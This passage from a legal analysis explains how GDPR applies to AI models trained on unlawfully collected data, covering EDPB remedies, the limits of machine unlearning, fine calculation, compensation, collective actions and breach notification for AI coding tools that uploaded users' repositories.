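In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB lists the measures an authority can take when a company had no legal basis for training. The authority may fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. Relevant factors include the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. An offer to retrain the model could persuade an authority not to order its deletion.

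The EDPB then considers three scenarios for the model's later use.

In the first scenario, the model retains personal data and the company that trained it keeps using it. If an authority orders the company to delete those data, the company can no longer use them in the model either. Without such an order, running the model is not automatically unlawful. The authority must examine whether training and operation serve separate purposes and how far the original breach affects the later use. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training counts against the company in the balancing test.

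In the second, another company deploys a model that retains personal data and must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The company should consider where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach, and look more closely if its own use creates greater risks. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive. If a regulator found that a provider had trained on secretly uploaded repositories, a company that then deployed the model could not claim it was unaware. Press reports about uploads are weaker evidence because they do not establish that any training took place.

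In the third scenario, the developer makes the model anonymous before deployment. The GDPR then no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not make that operation unlawful. The GDPR still applies to new personal data that users enter, and an authority can still penalise the original collection and training. A company cannot simply assert that its model is anonymous; the EDPB (2025) secretariat said in webinar slides that "the bar is high".

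IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* notes that the EDPB leaves authorities considerable discretion here too, so a developer cannot predict from the Opinion whether it will lose its model or only pay a fine.

If the model is anonymous, a company can keep a valuable product that it built with data it had no right to use. The EDPB's position is defensible because the GDPR protects people, and an anonymous model no longer exposes them. But it means the profit has to be removed through the fine. Authorities can consider the financial benefit of a breach when they set the fine, though they would struggle to work out how much the unlawful data contributed to the model.

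The three scenarios cover only training without a legal basis. The EDPB expressly left out other breaches, such as failing to inform people. A company that had a legal basis but gave inadequate notice would therefore fall outside the scenarios, although secrecy often undermines the legal basis too. National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, which the EDPB cites, forbids using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

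### What machine unlearning can remove

The surest way to remove someone's data from a model is to retrain the model without it. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less computation. They divided the training data into parts and trained a separate small model on each, so that deleting a record required retraining only one of them. The data must be divided before training, so the method does not help a company that has already trained a single large model on all of it.

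Other methods adjust the finished model. Maini and colleagues tested several in *TOFU* (2024), using language models they had trained on facts about 200 invented authors. None of the methods produced a model that behaved as if it had never been trained on the authors it was supposed to forget. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues found that compressing a model, a routine way to make it cheaper to run, could undo the apparent forgetting. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their general abilities retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% afterwards.

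Newer methods may work better, but these experiments show why a company cannot prove removal by asking the model a few questions and getting no answer. An authority should test the compressed versions that the company deploys and try to extract the data. The EDPB suggests letting people report outputs that repeat their data, so that the company can reproduce the problem and assess whether unlearning solves it.

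### How authorities calculate a fine

Article 83 caps fines at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of duties such as data protection by design, security, impact assessment and breach notification. The cap rises to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles, the rules on legal bases and consent, people's rights or the rules on transfers. Hidden collection will usually fall under the higher cap, because it breaches the transparency principle and the right to be informed. If linked operations break several rules, the total fine may not exceed the cap for the most serious breach.

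In *Case C-807/21* (2023), the CJEU clarified who can be fined and when. Berlin's data protection authority had fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.4 million in 2019, mainly for failing to ensure that it regularly erased tenant data it no longer needed. The files included proof of identity, tax data and health insurance data. A Berlin court rejected the fine because German law required the authority to attribute the breach to an identified person in the company's leadership.

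The CJEU held that an authority can fine a company directly, without identifying a responsible individual, but must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. This is fairly easy to show, because a company is at fault if it "could not be unaware" that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not realise that it was breaking the GDPR. Management need not have known about the conduct, so an AI company cannot escape a fine by showing that engineers built an upload feature without telling the board. If Z.ai's uploads broke the GDPR, its explanation that an indexing feature collected too much would better support an argument that it acted negligently, not intentionally, than a complete defence.

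The percentage cap on fines applies to the turnover of the whole "undertaking", a term from competition law for an economic unit that can include several companies. Pingen (2025), in *ECJ*, reports that the CJEU confirmed this in *ILVA* (C-383/23), a case about a Danish furniture chain that belongs to a larger group. An AI company therefore cannot lower the maximum by running its tool through a small subsidiary. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the “undertaking”* adds that the actual fine must reflect the fined company's real economic capacity, and that this assessment also takes the undertaking into account.

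The maximums for two hypothetical undertakings would be:

| | Annual turnover of €10 billion | Annual turnover of €300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of turnover | €200 million | €6 million |
| Maximum for less serious breaches | €200 million | €10 million |
| 4% of turnover | €400 million | €12 million |
| Maximum for more serious breaches | €400 million | €20 million |

The fixed amounts apply to the smaller undertaking because they are higher than the percentages, as they are for any undertaking with a turnover below €500 million. The higher maximum of €20 million is almost 7% of the smaller undertaking's €300 million turnover. If that company belonged to a group with a turnover of €10 billion, its maximum would be €400 million.

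A maximum is not a forecast. The fines against Google and WhatsApp were less than a tenth of what the GDPR allowed. To set the amount, the authority considers:

- how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered;
- whether it was intentional or negligent;
- what kinds of data were involved;
- what the company did to limit the damage, and how well it cooperated;
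- whether it had adequate technical safeguards;
- whether it had broken the rules before or ignored earlier orders;
- how the authority learned of the breach, and in particular whether the company reported it;
- any other relevant factor, such as the money the company made or saved.

Several of these points would count against a company whose tool uploaded complete projects by default, especially if an outside developer exposed the practice. Giving investigators the logs would count in the company's favour.

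### What people must prove to get compensation

Article 82 entitles anyone who has suffered damage from a breach of the GDPR to compensation from the controller or processor responsible. The damage can be financial, such as money stolen using a leaked password, or non-material, such as distress. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the CJEU restated that compensation requires a breach, actual damage and a causal link between them. The damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

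Losing control of personal data can count as damage even if nobody misuses the data. Uncertainty about whether a company has processed the data can also count. The claimant must prove that they suffered this harm, and someone who fears future misuse must show that the fear is well founded.

The claimant in that case had subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and requested access to his data 13 days later. When the optician refused, he demanded €1,000. The optician said he did this systematically to obtain compensation. The CJEU held that a claim fails if the claimant's own conduct was the determining cause of the damage, as when someone hands over data to create grounds for a claim. A developer who read about a coding tool's uploads and then installed it in the hope of suing would face the same objection.

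In German courts, claims for damages over lost control of personal data depend heavily on the evidence. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice again treated mere loss of control as damage, in a case about music-streaming users whose data had appeared on the darknet. Freshfields describes a higher regional court's dismissal of another claim, which is compatible with that ruling because the claimant had not proved a loss of control. A developer with a log showing that the server accepted a private repository therefore has a much stronger case than one who only knows that they used the tool. Someone whose email address was in the same repository but already public may have lost little control over it.

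Compensation is usually small. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that around €100 could be appropriate for loss of control alone. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR* explains that the seriousness of the company's fault does not affect the amount, so hiding the collection does not increase the award. Any punishment comes through fines, because compensation is only meant to make up for harm.

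If both the Lyon firm and its AI provider are responsible for the same damage, a client can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. The firm avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. A client can sue in the country where they live, so a French client does not have to sue in Ireland or California.

### Collective actions

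Few people will pay a lawyer to recover €100. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and to claim compensation where national law allows. Member states may also let such organisations complain or sue without anyone's authorisation, but the organisations cannot then claim compensation under the GDPR.

The EU's Representative Actions Directive also allows approved consumer organisations to seek injunctions and compensation for groups of consumers, including for breaches of the GDPR. National law determines whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out. Because these actions cover only consumers, a hobby programmer could benefit, but a freelancer using the same tool for work generally could not.

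If 2,000 clients each received €100, the total would be €200,000. An action on behalf of a million users with similar claims could cost a provider €100 million, which might exceed the fine. The organisation bringing the action would still have to show that those users had suffered damage, which is difficult if only the provider knows whose files it received.

### When an undisclosed upload is a notifiable breach

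The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to personal data being lost, altered, destroyed, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. Unlawful collection does not always meet this definition. If a consumer tool uploads files as its maker intended, the maker has probably broken the rules on transparency and legal bases, but its security has not necessarily failed. It would have a notifiable breach if, for example, an intruder or an unauthorised employee then opened the files.

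A business customer is in a different position. The Lyon firm should normally treat the upload as a breach, because its client file has gone to a company that was not authorised to hold it for its own purposes, and the firm's safeguards did not prevent this. The provider might object that it was already the firm's processor and so an authorised recipient, but the firm never authorised the separate copy.

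Under Article 33, a controller must notify its supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. According to the EDPB's guidelines, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A news report about a tool may not start the 72-hour period, but the controller should promptly check which versions its developers used and whether their logs show completed uploads. A failed upload, like that of ferstar's 313 MB archive, would not disclose anything to the provider.

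A processor that becomes aware of a breach must notify its customer without undue delay, and the customer may then have to inform its own regulator within three days. The Hacker News reports that xAI addressed the Grok Build uploads on X rather than in a security advisory. A social media post is a poor way to alert a business that may face that deadline.

If the breach is likely to create a high risk, the controller must also inform the people concerned. A list of names and unpaid bills might create such a risk, and a working password for the full customer database makes a high risk more likely. The Hacker News advises users to replace every password or key that Grok Build could have sent, including any deleted from the current files but still in the project's history. The firm should do this immediately, whether or not it has to notify anyone.

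The controller need not inform individuals if encryption makes the data unintelligible to anyone without authorisation, or if later measures have removed the high risk. ZCode's encryption would not qualify, because Z.ai held the key. Verified deletion might count as a later measure, but a promise to delete is much weaker evidence that the risk is gone. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the controller must inform them just as effectively in another way, such as a public announcement.

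In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring companies to notify authorities only of high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. The 72-hour rule applies unless legislators adopt that change. A company that decides not to notify must still document the breach, its effects and its response so that the authority can check the decision.
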